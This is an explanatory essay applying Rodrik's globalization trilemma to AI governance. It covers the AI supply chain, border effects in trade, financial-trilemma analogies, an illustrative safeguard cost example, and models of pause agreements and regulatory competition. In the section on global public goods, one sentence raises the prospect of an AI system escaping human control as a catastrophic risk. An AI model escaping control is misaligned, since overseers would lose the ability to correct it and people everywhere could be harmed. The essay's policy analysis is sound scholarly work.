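# Global AI Markets without Shared Government: The Globalization Trilemma and AI Governance

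## The trilemma of markets, states and democracy

The globalization trilemma is the claim that a country can have any two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics, but not all three in full. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik made this claim in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?* (2000), which he began by asking, "Can markets become international while politics remains local?" He was writing about goods, services and capital, but the question applies at least as well to artificial intelligence. A company in California can sell access to one AI model, running on chips made in Taiwan, to a hospital in Kenya and a school in Poland in the same minute, while the laws on what the model may do, and the courts that enforce them, stop at each country's border.

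Rodrik's definitions are narrower than everyday usage. Full international economic integration means that national jurisdictions no longer impede trade in goods, services or capital, so prices end up nearly the same everywhere. A nation-state is a territorial body with independent powers to make and administer law. Mass politics, which he later called democratic politics, needs an unrestricted franchise, a high degree of political mobilization, and institutions that respond to the groups that mobilize. The last condition matters a great deal, because a country can hold free elections and still fail it if the winners have no control over the decisions people voted about.

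He built the claim by analogy with the standard macroeconomic result that a country cannot fix its exchange rate, let capital move freely and run its own monetary policy all at the same time. A government that wants the first two has to accept whatever interest rate keeps the exchange rate fixed.

The analogy between the monetary and political trilemmas is loose. The monetary version follows from what investors do when two interest rates differ, while the political version rests on claims about how borders affect trade and what voters will tolerate, both of which critics have disputed. The political version also concerns extremes, so countries can have some of each of the three goods. Rodrik placed the world of 2000 somewhere between the corners of his triangle.

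### Why borders divide markets

Rodrik argues that borders would hinder trade even without tariffs, because the law changes there. A local court may be unwilling to enforce a contract between residents of two countries, and an international court is often unable to. Reputation also deters cheating less across borders, because merchants in different countries have fewer acquaintances in common. And no contract covers everything. In an example Rodrik borrows from the economist Jean Tirole, nobody signs an agreement with a soda company about exploding bottles, so consumers rely on their country's product liability law for protection. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot also needs that kind of protection, but the company behind the chatbot may keep its offices, servers and assets on another continent.

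*Feasible Globalizations* (Rodrik, 2002) cites an estimate by John McCallum to show how much national borders reduce trade. McCallum estimated that two Canadian provinces traded about 20 times as much with each other as a province traded with a US state equally far away. *National Borders, Trade and Migration* (Helliwell, 1997) found a similar ratio for 1988 to 1990, and signs that it fell afterwards as the US–Canada free trade agreement took hold.

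The number did not survive closer work. Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, pointed out that McCallum had left something out of his equation. Their own version is

xᵢⱼ = (yᵢ yⱼ / Y) × (tᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))^(1−σ)

where xᵢⱼ is exports from region i to region j, yᵢ and yⱼ are the incomes of the two regions, Y is world income, and tᵢⱼ is the factor by which trade costs raise the price. The exponent is negative, because σ, the ease with which buyers swap one region's goods for another's, exceeds one. The P terms are what McCallum lacked. They stand for each region's average barrier against all its partners. When a border makes it harder for Ontario to sell to Ohio, Ontario's P rises, and Ontario sells more to Quebec even though nothing between Ontario and Quebec has changed.

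On 1993 data, McCallum's equation puts trade between two Canadian provinces at 16.4 times trade between a province and a US state, while the corrected method gives a ratio of 10.7. The border reduces trade between Canada and the United States by 44 percent, to 0.56 of what it would otherwise be. It also raises trade among the provinces about sixfold, because a small economy with a barrier against its huge neighbor has few other places to sell. Dividing six by 0.56 gives 10.7. On US data, McCallum's equation puts trade between two states at only 1.5 times trade between a state and a province.

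Anderson and van Wincoop estimate that borders reduce trade among rich countries by between a fifth and a half, far less than the 95 percent that "20 times" suggests. Rodrik acknowledged in 2002 that later studies had shrunk the figure. The revision weakens his illustration more than his argument, because a 44 percent reduction is large for two countries with so few formal barriers between them. That estimate is also for goods in the early 1990s. Cloud services have no freight costs, so differences in law probably account for a larger share of any border effect on AI services than they do for goods.

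There are two ways to lower these barriers. Shallow integration cuts tariffs and quotas at the border while each country keeps its own domestic rules. Deep integration removes the differences between countries' rules. Rodrik takes the distinction from the economist Robert Lawrence. The trilemma depends on it, because only deep integration conflicts with parliaments' role in making domestic rules.

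Many economists think the collision is worth it. Rodrik replies that differences between national institutions are useful. Markets need institutions to create, regulate, stabilize and legitimate them, and quite different sets of institutions can do this. Americans and Europeans disagree about how much luck determines who gets rich, so they have built different welfare states. Japan long provided social insurance through lifetime employment in large firms and protection for farming and small shops, and this arrangement shaped how its banks supervised its companies. If a country changes one institution to match a foreign standard, others no longer fit. For AI, the argument would be that a country's rules on automated hiring, for example, have to fit its labor law, and a world standard would fit only some countries' labor law.

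### The three corners

Keeping both economic integration and nation-states leads to what the journalist Thomas Friedman named the golden straitjacket. Governments write their tax and regulatory codes to attract trade and capital, leaving voters a choice that Friedman compared to Pepsi or Coke. Rodrik's historical example is the gold standard, under which governments put the value of the currency ahead of jobs at home. It broke down between the world wars, once voting rights had expanded and workers had organized.

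In 2002 Rodrik added the example of Argentina. Its government had liberalized, privatized and courted foreign investors for a decade, and in 2001 it broke its commitments to public employees, pensioners, provinces and bank depositors to keep paying its foreign creditors. Investors left anyway because they doubted that Argentines would accept this. After days of riots that December, the president and the economy minister resigned. This is good evidence that this corner of the trilemma is unstable in a democracy when it causes severe economic hardship, but weaker evidence about AI rules, which have not so far caused comparable losses.

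Under the golden straitjacket, every country would keep its own AI statute and regulator, but the statute would contain nothing that might lead a developer to withhold a model or an investor to put a data center elsewhere. Parliaments could still debate the wording of warning labels, but they could not make developers pay for the harm their models do unless competing countries did so too.

Global federalism keeps integration and democracy and moves law-making above the nation state. Rodrik's model is the United States, where the states differ on taxes and regulation but a constitution, a national government and federal courts hold the market together. Even there, he notes, state borders deter some trade. Politics would move to the global level without shrinking, as the fiercest American political fights have moved to Washington. For AI, an elected body, or one answerable to elected bodies,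 would decide which models anyone may sell anywhere, and a court would issue rulings that bind developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou alike. National AI agencies would remain, with about the same standing as an American state's insurance department.

The Bretton Woods compromise keeps nation-states and democracy and limits economic integration. It is named after the economic order that governments set up after the Second World War, which included the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). As Rodrik describes the rules, countries could run their economies as they liked if they removed some border restrictions and generally treated their trading partners alike. The negotiators effectively left out agriculture and textiles. Safeguard clauses let governments restore trade barriers when imports overwhelmed an industry, and the rules encouraged capital controls. Western Europe built its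 welfare states within this system, and much of East Asia built its export industries. Governments largely abandoned it in the 1980s, when they freed capital flows and began to negotiate over domestic regulations.

For AI, the compromise would mean low tariffs on chips and servers and equal treatment for foreign developers, while each country would decide what a model may do on its territory. As a result, some products would arrive late, cost more or never come. The original compromise relied on controls that a state could operate, such as customs posts or limits on currency transfers, and it is not obvious what the equivalent control for an AI model would be.

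Rodrik ended his 2000 article with a bet on global federalism within about a hundred years. He reasoned that technology would make both trade and distant government easier, and that people would give up neither the gains from integrated markets nor the vote. He expected exporters and multinational firms to join labor groups and environmentalists in pressing for world rules. For the next twenty years, though, he thought either the straitjacket or a protectionist backlash was more likely.

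By 2002 Rodrik was calling federalism on a global scale "at best a century away" and arguing for a renewed Bretton Woods compromise. He considered the straitjacket feasible but undesirable, and global federalism desirable but infeasible. This was a modest change from his earlier position. He moved his forecast for global federalism from within a century to no sooner than a century, and added advice to accept a thinner globalization in the meantime and write better rules for it.

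### Which parts of AI cross borders

How strongly the trilemma constrains AI governance depends on what is being traded. AI reaches its users through a supply chain, which analysts divide into layers in different ways. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, lists computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* (Global Governance Institute, 2026) follows Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and starts one layer lower, with energy. This gives five layers, from the bottom up: energy, chips, data centers, models and applications.

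Energy is the least mobile of AI's inputs. A data center needs power from its local grid, which favors countries that build power plants quickly. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that China will have the electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, more than double the projected US capacity. Less efficient Chinese hardware offsets much of that lead. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing, so the 280 gigawatts are equivalent to about 110 gigawatts with Nvidia hardware.

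Chips cross borders like other goods, in large and growing volumes. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a Minneapolis Federal Reserve paper, Waugh (2026) sorted US customs codes by whether the product is used to build or run AI infrastructure. These products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Their value had grown by 73 percent since 2023, compared with 3 percent for everything else, and much of the trade was exempt from tariffs. Mexico and Taiwan together accounted for about half of all US trade in these products. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) find exports rising in the economies that supply the components. This trade is a form of shallow integration and requires no agreement about what AI may do.

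The global AI market depends on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026); the Global Governance Institute puts its share at 90 percent. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print such chips. According to Rhodium Group, two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85 percent of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. China leads the refining of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. Any of these states can interrupt the trade, and the United States already does so through export controls that ban sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

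Data centers stay where they are built, and the United States hosts 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Because data centers vary in size, chips are a better measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

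*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that an AI supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely through the cloud. A country with no large data center can therefore still be a heavy user of AI, but it has no server inside its borders that its courts could order someone to switch off.

Models cross borders most easily, in two ways that leave the host state, where people use the product, in different positions. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers and answers requests over the network. The developer or its home state can withdraw it. Rhodium Group recounts how US export controls shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 for all users within days of its launch in 2026. An open-weight model is a file of trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Nobody can take it back, which appeals to governments that fear being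 cut off. But the host state can no longer press the developer to change how the downloaded copies behave, and has to deal with each user in its territory.

Few countries make competitive models of either kind. In 2025 the United States released 45 notable models and China 31, and no other country reached ten. American developers have made every model that advanced the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months. Chinese developers lead in downloads of open-weight models. They accounted for 41 percent of 2025 model downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, and American developers for 31 percent. Downloads are a poor proxy for use, but a ten-point gap is hard to dismiss when downloads of Chinese models exceeded two billion.

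Smaller economies do best in applications, the products people use directly. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) covers 1,246 AI producers in 32 economies, each worth more than $500 million. Nearly 700 are American, around 250 are Chinese and 59 are in the euro area. Most of the value in Taiwan and South Korea is in computing hardware, while in the euro area, Canada, Israel, Singapore and several other economies it is in applications, which usually run on someone else's model.

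The same data show a small parallel to the Canadian puzzle. AI firms in the United States make 64 percent of their investment deals at home, and those in China 74 percent, which Rishabh and Shreeti call home bias. The two figures are similar but probably have different explanations. More than half the firms on the list are American, so American investors who ignored borders might still make close to 64 percent of their deals at home. Only about a fifth are Chinese, so the border, or the politics around it, seems to explain most of China's 74 percent.

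## Theory: must the three goals conflict over AI?

Rodrik's case for the trilemma rests on four premises: markets need rules, countries want different rules, differing rules obstruct integration, and removing the differences takes decisions away from national voters. The argument works only if all four are true, so the trilemma could hold for banking or farm goods but not for AI.

### The four premises

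The AI market grew very large with little law written specifically for it, but developers and customers still relied on contract law, copyright and product liability, and on courts to enforce them. Older law works less well for harm to outsiders, such as someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such harms may occur far from the country where the developer built the system. So the first premise holds, although the rules the market needs may be mostly general ones.

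The second premise is true of some rules and not others. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on AI safety regulation, reports a study by von Ingersleben-Seip which found that countries had adopted common technical standards for AI but not common ethical ones. The data suggested that countries wanted different ethical standards and were not just free-riding on each other's work. The distinction matters because a country that free-rides can still gain from a common rule, while a country that disagrees with the rule loses something by accepting it. Disagreement is easy to find over speech, privacy and automated hiring. There is less over models that would help someone build a biological weapon, though even there governments may differ on how much growth they would give up to reduce the risk.

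Some differences between countries' rules obstruct trade much more than others. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) lists the costs to a company of finding out what each country requires, adapting the product, and perhaps running regional versions that cannot share users. American and European consumer protection laws differ, yet firms sell much the same goods in both places with different warranties and disclosures. How much an AI rule obstructs trade depends a lot on which stage of production it covers. If a country restricts what a chatbot may tell children, a developer can comply by adding a filter there. A rule about which books a developer may use for training could require a separate model, or one model that satisfies the strictest country. Sometimes the developer does not offer the product at all. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not ship Siri AI to iPhone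 users in the EU, as Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) recounts. Apple blamed an impasse over the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law, not an AI law.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Coordination does have drawbacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among them lost sovereignty, less experimentation with different rules, and less room to fit rules to local institutions. But voters in a small country that imports all its AI have little control to lose, because they have almost no say in how foreign developers train and test their models. A vote in a joint body might give them more. A model from banking helps show when it would.

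### Schoenmaker's financial trilemma

*The Financial Trilemma* (Schoenmaker, 2011) argues that countries cannot combine financial stability, cross-border banking and national control over financial policy. Democracy is not one of these three goals, so a dictatorship would face the same conflict.

In his model a bank is failing. A rescue would cost C and bring social benefits B, mainly by stopping the trouble from spreading to other banks. A planner who cared about everybody would rescue the bank whenever B is greater than C. But the benefits fall in several countries, with a fraction h in the bank's home country. The governments meet in the middle of the crisis, each offers some money, and the bank survives only if the offers cover C. Each government would rather that the others paid. If no country's own benefit covers the whole bill, the governments can end up in an equilibrium where everyone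 offers nothing and the bank closes. Schoenmaker assumes that the home country has the largest share of the benefits, so a rescue happens only if

h > C / B

As banks expand abroad, h falls, and governments let more banks fail that are worth saving. Schoenmaker estimates h from the share of their business that the world's 60 largest banks did at home in 2005. The share averaged 86 percent for Asian-Pacific banks, 78 percent for American banks and 53 percent for European banks. If the benefits of a rescue were one and a half times its cost (C/B = 0.67), then at these averages the Asian-Pacific and American governments would pay for it, but the European governments would not.

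The argument is weakest in its choice of equilibrium, because governments could also agree to share the cost of rescuing the bank. Schoenmaker thinks this is unlikely because crises are rare, so a government that refuses to pay has little reason to fear that others will refuse next time. Governments deal with each other over AI rules every year, which makes cooperation somewhat more likely than in his model.

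AI safeguards also differ from bank rescues because a developer has to adopt them before an accident. *The Other Trilemma*, on the economics blog Money and Banking, extended the argument to precautions in banking. Banks have to pay for resilience in good times, for example by holding more capital, and national regulators have less reason to make them do so if much of the benefit goes abroad.

### A worked example for AI

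The numbers here are invented for illustration. A safeguard on a powerful model costs its home state C = 30 and prevents worldwide harm of H = 100. The home state bears a share a of that harm, and the host states bear the rest. If the home state counts only its own losses, it acts alone when

aH > C

At a = 0.5, it requires the safeguard because a cost of 30 avoids a loss of 50. At a = 0.2, the same cost would avoid a loss of only 20, so it does nothing, and the world misses a net gain of 70.

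If all the states pool the decision, they compare 100 with 30 and adopt the safeguard whatever a is. If they split the cost in proportion to the harm each avoids, the home state pays 6, the host states pay 24, and every state is better off. If the host states outvote the home state and make it pay the whole cost, it loses 10 and has no reason to join. The host states could pay it to join, but if there are forty of them and each would gain only 2, none would pay the 10 alone, and Schoenmaker's problem returns. Pooling also takes the choice away from some voters, because a host state that suffers little harm and values a faster or cheaper model gets the safeguard anyway.

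The host states could instead threaten to close their markets unless the home state requires the safeguard. Suppose that using the model is worth 40 to them and that the developer earns 15 from their business. By closing their markets, the host states would avoid 80 in harm, though they would lose the 40 from using the model, so the home state should believe the threat. The home state would lose 15 in foreign earnings if the markets closed but only a net 10 if it required the safeguard, so it would choose the safeguard. If only 5 in foreign earnings were at stake, it would let the markets close. The host states would still gain 40, but the world as a whole would gain 35, half of the 70 it would gain from the safeguard.

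This argument assumes that the harm enters a country through products sold there. If 90 percent of the harm would cross the border anyway, closing the market would spare the host states only 8 in harm while they still gave up 40, so their threat to close the market is not credible. Open-weight models fit this case, because a host state has no shipment to stop and a developer that gives its model away may have no local sales to lose. Cyberattacks are similar, because a criminal in a third country can use a model to attack a hospital in a country that has banned the model.

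| Situation | Safeguard? | Home state | Host states | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state decides alone, a = 0.5 | Yes | +20 | +50 | +70 |
| Home state decides alone, a = 0.2 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States pool the decision and share the cost, a = 0.2 | Yes | +14 | +56 | +70 |
| Host states threaten to close markets; harm comes only with the product, a = 0.2 | Yes | −10 | +80 | +70 |
| Same threat; 90 percent of the harm crosses anyway, a = 0.2 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

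Nobody has measured a, the home state's share of the harm, for AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its own developers and immediate users, unlike the risks of nuclear weapons. That would make the home state's share fairly large. The size of the harm also matters, because the home state compares the cost of a safeguard with aH, not a alone. Suppose H is 10,000 and the home state bears only 4 percent of it, roughly America's share of the world's population. Its expected loss is then 400, so it should pay 30 to avoid that loss even without foreign pressure. Free-riding is therefore probably not the main obstacle for the gravest risks. The larger doubt is whether a safeguard in one country prevents the harm, as the example assumes.

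### When a rival can cause the same harm

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops that assumption. In this formal model, two countries develop advanced AI, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries. In the baseline, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader, so when the leader pauses, the follower also slows down and needs 12 months to catch up. After that, the leader's pause no longer slows the follower. Some domestic safety rules raise the risk to the world in this model. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but it slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up with a very capable system of its own.

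Both countries gain if they pause together and continue only their safety research, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Gan finds that they can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so with each month a cheater could reach the frontier at which development paused more quickly, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so more equal rivals need tighter monitoring.

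These dates depend on an imagined scenario, so they are not a sound basis for planning. The more useful part is the argument that two governments can get the same result as a pooled decision through inspections and a credible threat to resume work, without a common legislature. This is a good reason to doubt that global federalism is the only way to keep a market both integrated and safe.

How hard it is for governments to cooperate on AI depends on what each one wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to race no matter what the other does, while in an assurance game, each prefers restraint if it can trust the other to show restraint too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI governance has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but acknowledges two works that disagree. Abraham and colleagues found a prisoner's dilemma for only some of the values in their model and an assurance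 game for the rest. Katzke and Futerman regard the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust. If they are right, governments need good verification more than they need a body that can overrule them.

### Regulatory competition

States also compete for firms and can use their rules to do it. In the worked example, suppose that developers would leave a home state that required the safeguard, and that losing them would cost the state another 25. Its total cost would then be 55, so it would refuse even at a = 0.5, where its own benefit is 50. The extra cost would disappear if every state that might host the developers adopted the safeguard at once.

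Lancieri and colleagues describe this competition as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. Evasion is hard for car makers, because customs officers can seize cars, but much easier for companies that sell something intangible. Google, for example, scanned the books for its searchable library, Google Books, in the United States, where the fair use doctrine protected it, and still showed the results to readers in Europe.

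Governments can respond effectively if they are large enough. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to produce data wherever they keep it. Small states can gain by attracting companies instead. Ireland offered low taxes and light regulation, technology companies brought well-paid jobs, and other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched the incentives.

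The game can end in four ways. Many local regimes may coexist at little cost. Governments may agree to harmonize their rules. Firms may apply one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere, an outcome called the Brussels effect when the jurisdiction is the EU. Governments may also insist on incompatible rules and split the market. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect a split market with occasional cooperation, because governments consider the technology too important to leave to foreign rules. They also warn that companies could play governments off against each other until little regulation is left. Their model is verbal, so governments cannot use it to estimate how strict a rule would have to be before developers left.

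Competition does not always weaken rules. *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (Smuha, 2021) points out that good regulation can encourage people to use AI and give firms legal certainty, so a country might compete by regulating early. But a government that regulates only what it can reach may do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between the developer of a general AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for each. A weak minimum that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer does less when it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Well-placed rules can leave both firms better off and the product safer. The game has no countries in it, but many host states have the specialists inside their borders and the developer outside,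 so they may be able to bind only the specialists.

### Which problems need global rules?

A country's education policy changes what it exports, and its highway speed limits affect the world price of oil. If every such spillover justified a global rule, states would have few decisions left. *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* (Rodrik, 2019) therefore recognizes only two clear cases for binding global rules.

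One is a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. Limits on carbon emissions are his example. A small country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and barely changes the climate, so it does too little. The other case is a beggar-thy-neighbor policy, which benefits a country only to the extent that it harms others, and wastes something as well. With p for the policies of the home country h and a foreign country f, their welfare is

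home: w(pₕ) + T(pₕ − p_f)

foreign: w(p_f) − T(pₕ − p_f)

T is a pure transfer from one country to the other. If the two countries are identical, they push their policies equally far, so the transfers cancel out and both end up with a lower w. Examples include export cartels, pure tax havens, tariffs that a large country uses to force down the price of its imports, and limits on sales of a rare metal to exploit a monopoly. Withholding AI chips mainly to hold other countries back may also belong in this category.

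Rodrik says that most disputed policies fit neither description. His examples include lax financial regulation, tariffs that protect jobs, and data localization, which requires firms to keep data inside the country. He argues that the country that adopts a bad policy of this kind usually suffers most from it, and that democracies should be free to make their own mistakes. Stiglitz and Rodrik (2024) likewise argue in *Rethinking Global Governance* that, for most countries, international discipline should be presumed only for beggar-thy-neighbor policies.

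Most effects of AI on labor fail this test. Suppose American companies replace foreign bookkeepers with a model. The bookkeepers lose their income, but the companies would gain just as much if every bookkeeper found a better job the next day, so the gain doesn't depend on the harm. A country that blocks the model to protect its own bookkeepers mostly burdens its own businesses. Tax is the exception. If developers book their profits in a haven where they do no real work, other governments lose money they could have spent on displaced workers. This supports a global rule on taxing profits, but not one on automation.

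Privacy mostly fails the test as well, because weak privacy law mainly exposes a country's own residents, and other countries can set conditions for foreign firms that handle their residents' data. Setting such conditions is harder inside a deeply integrated market. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so kept it from enforcing the EU's privacy law. Other EU members cannot easily shut out firms based in Ireland, so they have a reason to enforce the law jointly that countries outside the EU lack.

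Among the risks from AI, catastrophic risk comes closest to being a global problem like carbon emissions. If a system escapes human control or helps someone start a pandemic, no country can opt out of the consequences. The comparison is imperfect, because a few states are home to nearly all frontier developers and each of them can change the risk a great deal. In finance, by contrast, Rodrik argues that American regulators before 2008 needed "a better sense of the national interest," not more concern for the world, because the United States would bear the cost of a crisis first. Schoenmaker also started from national self-interest but concluded that Europe should pool its powers. The two conclusions are compatible, since European banks did nearly half of their business abroad and American banks less than a quarter.

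Rodrik's argument does not cover irreversible damage. He is probably right that a government harmed by its own bad policy has reason to correct it. After a financial crisis, the government can correct its policy, and foreigners recover too. But a large enough AI disaster may leave no second chance for anyone, including people in countries that had no say in the policy. That risk justifies binding rules for a narrow class of dangers, even when the home state has sound incentives and only its judgment is poor.

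For everything else, Rodrik proposes rules for how governments make decisions but leaves the decisions to them. A treaty might require a government to publish its evidence and hear the people affected before it bans or approves a model. He thinks such rules would help somewhat at best and do no harm at worst. He distrusts more ambitious agreements partly because large firms help write them. Drug manufacturers and their trade association were the biggest lobbyists on American trade policy, well ahead of the unions.

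His 2025 book, *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World*, seems to go further in this direction. *Global Federalism as Part of the Resistance* (2026), a post on the blog Real Progress in English, describes Rodrik as allowing for limited coordination through "global traffic lights" while expecting more from national and local experiments than from global governance. He takes this view even of climate change, his standard example of a global public good. The blogger, who favors global federalism, replies that national experiments are too small to address climate change and too weak to restrain multinational technology companies. The reply seems right about catastrophic AI risk, since a local experiment in Denmark cannot make a model in California safe. Rodrik's preference for national and local experiments holds up better for labor and privacy.

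### Objections to the trilemma

Some critics doubt that the three goals conflict at all. In *The great trilemma*, Stein (2016) examined the assumptions behind arguments that material interests make the goals incompatible. Such arguments typically hold only if trade makes many voters poorer, those voters blame trade, and the government fails to compensate them. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, a government could tax the gains from imported AI and pay the people who lose their jobs, and then integration need not provoke a backlash. But the four premises do not depend on anyone becoming poorer, since voters may want stricter rules on facial recognition even if they profit from it. Stein also describes how any two of the goals put pressure on the third.

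Thomas Palley attacks the trilemma more directly in *The Fallacy of the Globalization Trilemma* (2017), citing the Netherlands and Sweden as highly globalized, democratic nation-states. He replaces Rodrik's trilemma with a dilemma between globalization and policy space, meaning the range of results that a government can achieve. He argues that more globalization leaves less policy space, in dictatorships as well as democracies. Democracies still hold elections as before, but the range of results those elections can produce narrows.

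Much of this disagreement is about words. Rodrik's definition of democratic politics requires institutions that respond to voters, so he would describe what Palley calls a loss of content as a loss of democracy. The two countries are also weaker counterexamples than they appear. As EU members, both have moved part of their law-making above the nation-state, and neither is integrated with the whole world in Rodrik's full sense.

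Palley's later version is harder to answer. In *National Policy Space*, Palley (2021) argues that countries choose how far to integrate, in what way, and in which areas. They can open one market and protect another. They can also negotiate deep integration with high labor and environmental standards, an option he finds missing from Rodrik's triangle. Depending on the rules, integration may shrink policy space in one direction and expand it in another. He separates formal sovereignty, the legal right to decide, from effective sovereignty, the ability to control what happens inside the country. In the worked example with a = 0.2, the host states begin with full formal sovereignty and suffer harm of 80. By pooling the decision, they give up some formal sovereignty and gain a good deal of effective sovereignty.

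This is a useful correction for AI, because a country can choose differently for each layer of the supply chain. It could import chips freely, require hospitals to use local data centers, and license only the riskiest models. Rodrik could correctly reply that a government making such choices has stopped short of full integration, but the trilemma then rules out fewer policies. Palley adds that a country that stays out can lose policy space simply because others integrate, and that choices can become hard to reverse. A health service that has built its records around one foreign model may find it harder to switch than to accept rules it dislikes, until a crisis forces an abrupt break.

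The same blog quotes Massimo Morelli and Eugenio Peluso, who object from the other side that Rodrik defines democracy too narrowly, as mass politics, and leaves out rights, courts and the separation of powers. Populist leaders may attack those while they restrict trade, so giving up globalization does not guarantee that democracy survives. The point is fair, but Rodrik's argument does not depend on that guarantee. He argues that limits on integration leave room for democratic choice, which a country can still use badly.

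Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is about the power of foreign governments rather than markets. Trade gives a state power over any partner that would suffer more if it stopped. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany, which had made itself the main customer of several smaller countries in southeastern Europe. A small country can protect itself by spreading its trade over many partners, so that no single one can do it much damage. On this view, more integration can mean more sovereignty, contrary to what the trilemma suggests.

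But diversification requires a choice of suppliers, and few companies supply frontier models or the machines that print the best chips. Speaking on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby calls complete independence a pipe dream, since even the United States lacks it. He recommends instead that European leaders build up the parts of the supply chain where they are already strong, so that they can bargain for access to models. That might work for the Netherlands, which makes the chip-printing machines, but Kenya has no comparable leverage. Its best protection is probably a downloaded open-weight model, which no foreign government can withdraw. Neither strategy gives voters much say over how developers train the next model. Hirschman also considered diversification insufficient, and wanted to take the power to interfere with trade away from individual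 nations.

### Other "AI trilemmas"

Several writers use "trilemma" for different conflicts. An essay in the Spanish magazine Telos models its version on Rodrik's, but its three goals are global AI governance, national sovereignty and democratic values. Rodrik's version has an integrated market as a goal instead of global governance, and treats global governance as one possible way out of the trilemma. The difference matters in practice because a country could escape the conflict in Telos by giving up on global rules and still face foreign models, foreign pressure on its regulations and harm from abroad.

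Piergiuseppe Fortunato, a United Nations economist, writes in Social Europe that no political system has yet combined public control of strategic AI infrastructure, democratic accountability and competitiveness. In his account, China gives up accountability, the United States gives up public control, and Europe risks giving up competitiveness. He does not consider this pattern in three cases inevitable, and attributes it to political choices, such as those about ownership and investment, that democracies could make differently. His trilemma also differs from Rodrik's in that it is about who owns and controls the technology rather than where laws are made.

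Mallaby's own trilemma is about American policy. Washington wants to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and measures that serve one of these aims can hurt another. The conflict between calming the public and keeping innovation alive would exist even in a country that did not trade in AI.

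## Country statistics and opinion surveys

Economists have tested the trilemma by scoring countries on integration, sovereignty and democracy, and checking whether a higher score on one goes with lower scores on the others. Their results depend heavily on how they measure sovereignty. None of these scores covers AI, but researchers have recently surveyed people about who should regulate it.

### Do countries have a fixed budget?

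If countries had a fixed budget to spend on the three goals, a country that bought more of one would have to buy less of another. Aizenman and Ito (2020), in *The Political-Economy Trilemma*, applied this idea to 139 countries between 1975 and 2016. They looked for weights a, b and c, which work like prices, that would make

a × globalization + b × democracy + c × sovereignty = 1

in every country and year. Each index runs from 0 to 1. If all the weights are positive and the sum stays close to 1, a country that raises one score has to lower at least one other.

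Aizenman and Ito's globalization index combines openness to trade and capital, the number of treaties and international organizations a country has joined, and contacts between people, such as phone calls, tourism and migration. The democracy index combines a standard rating of political institutions with a measure of how many obstacles a leader faces in changing policy. The sovereignty index is more unusual, giving a country a high score if one party holds all the power in government, the government controls the legislature, and nationalists run the executive. They reason that a fragmented coalition finds it harder to pursue policies that benefit only its own country.

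For developing countries, they estimated weights of about 0.35 on globalization, 0.70 on democracy and 0.80 on sovereignty, and concluded that these countries face a trilemma. Between the late 1970s and 2009–2016, average scores in emerging markets rose from 0.20 to 0.52 for globalization and from 0.46 to 0.68 for democracy, but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for sovereignty.

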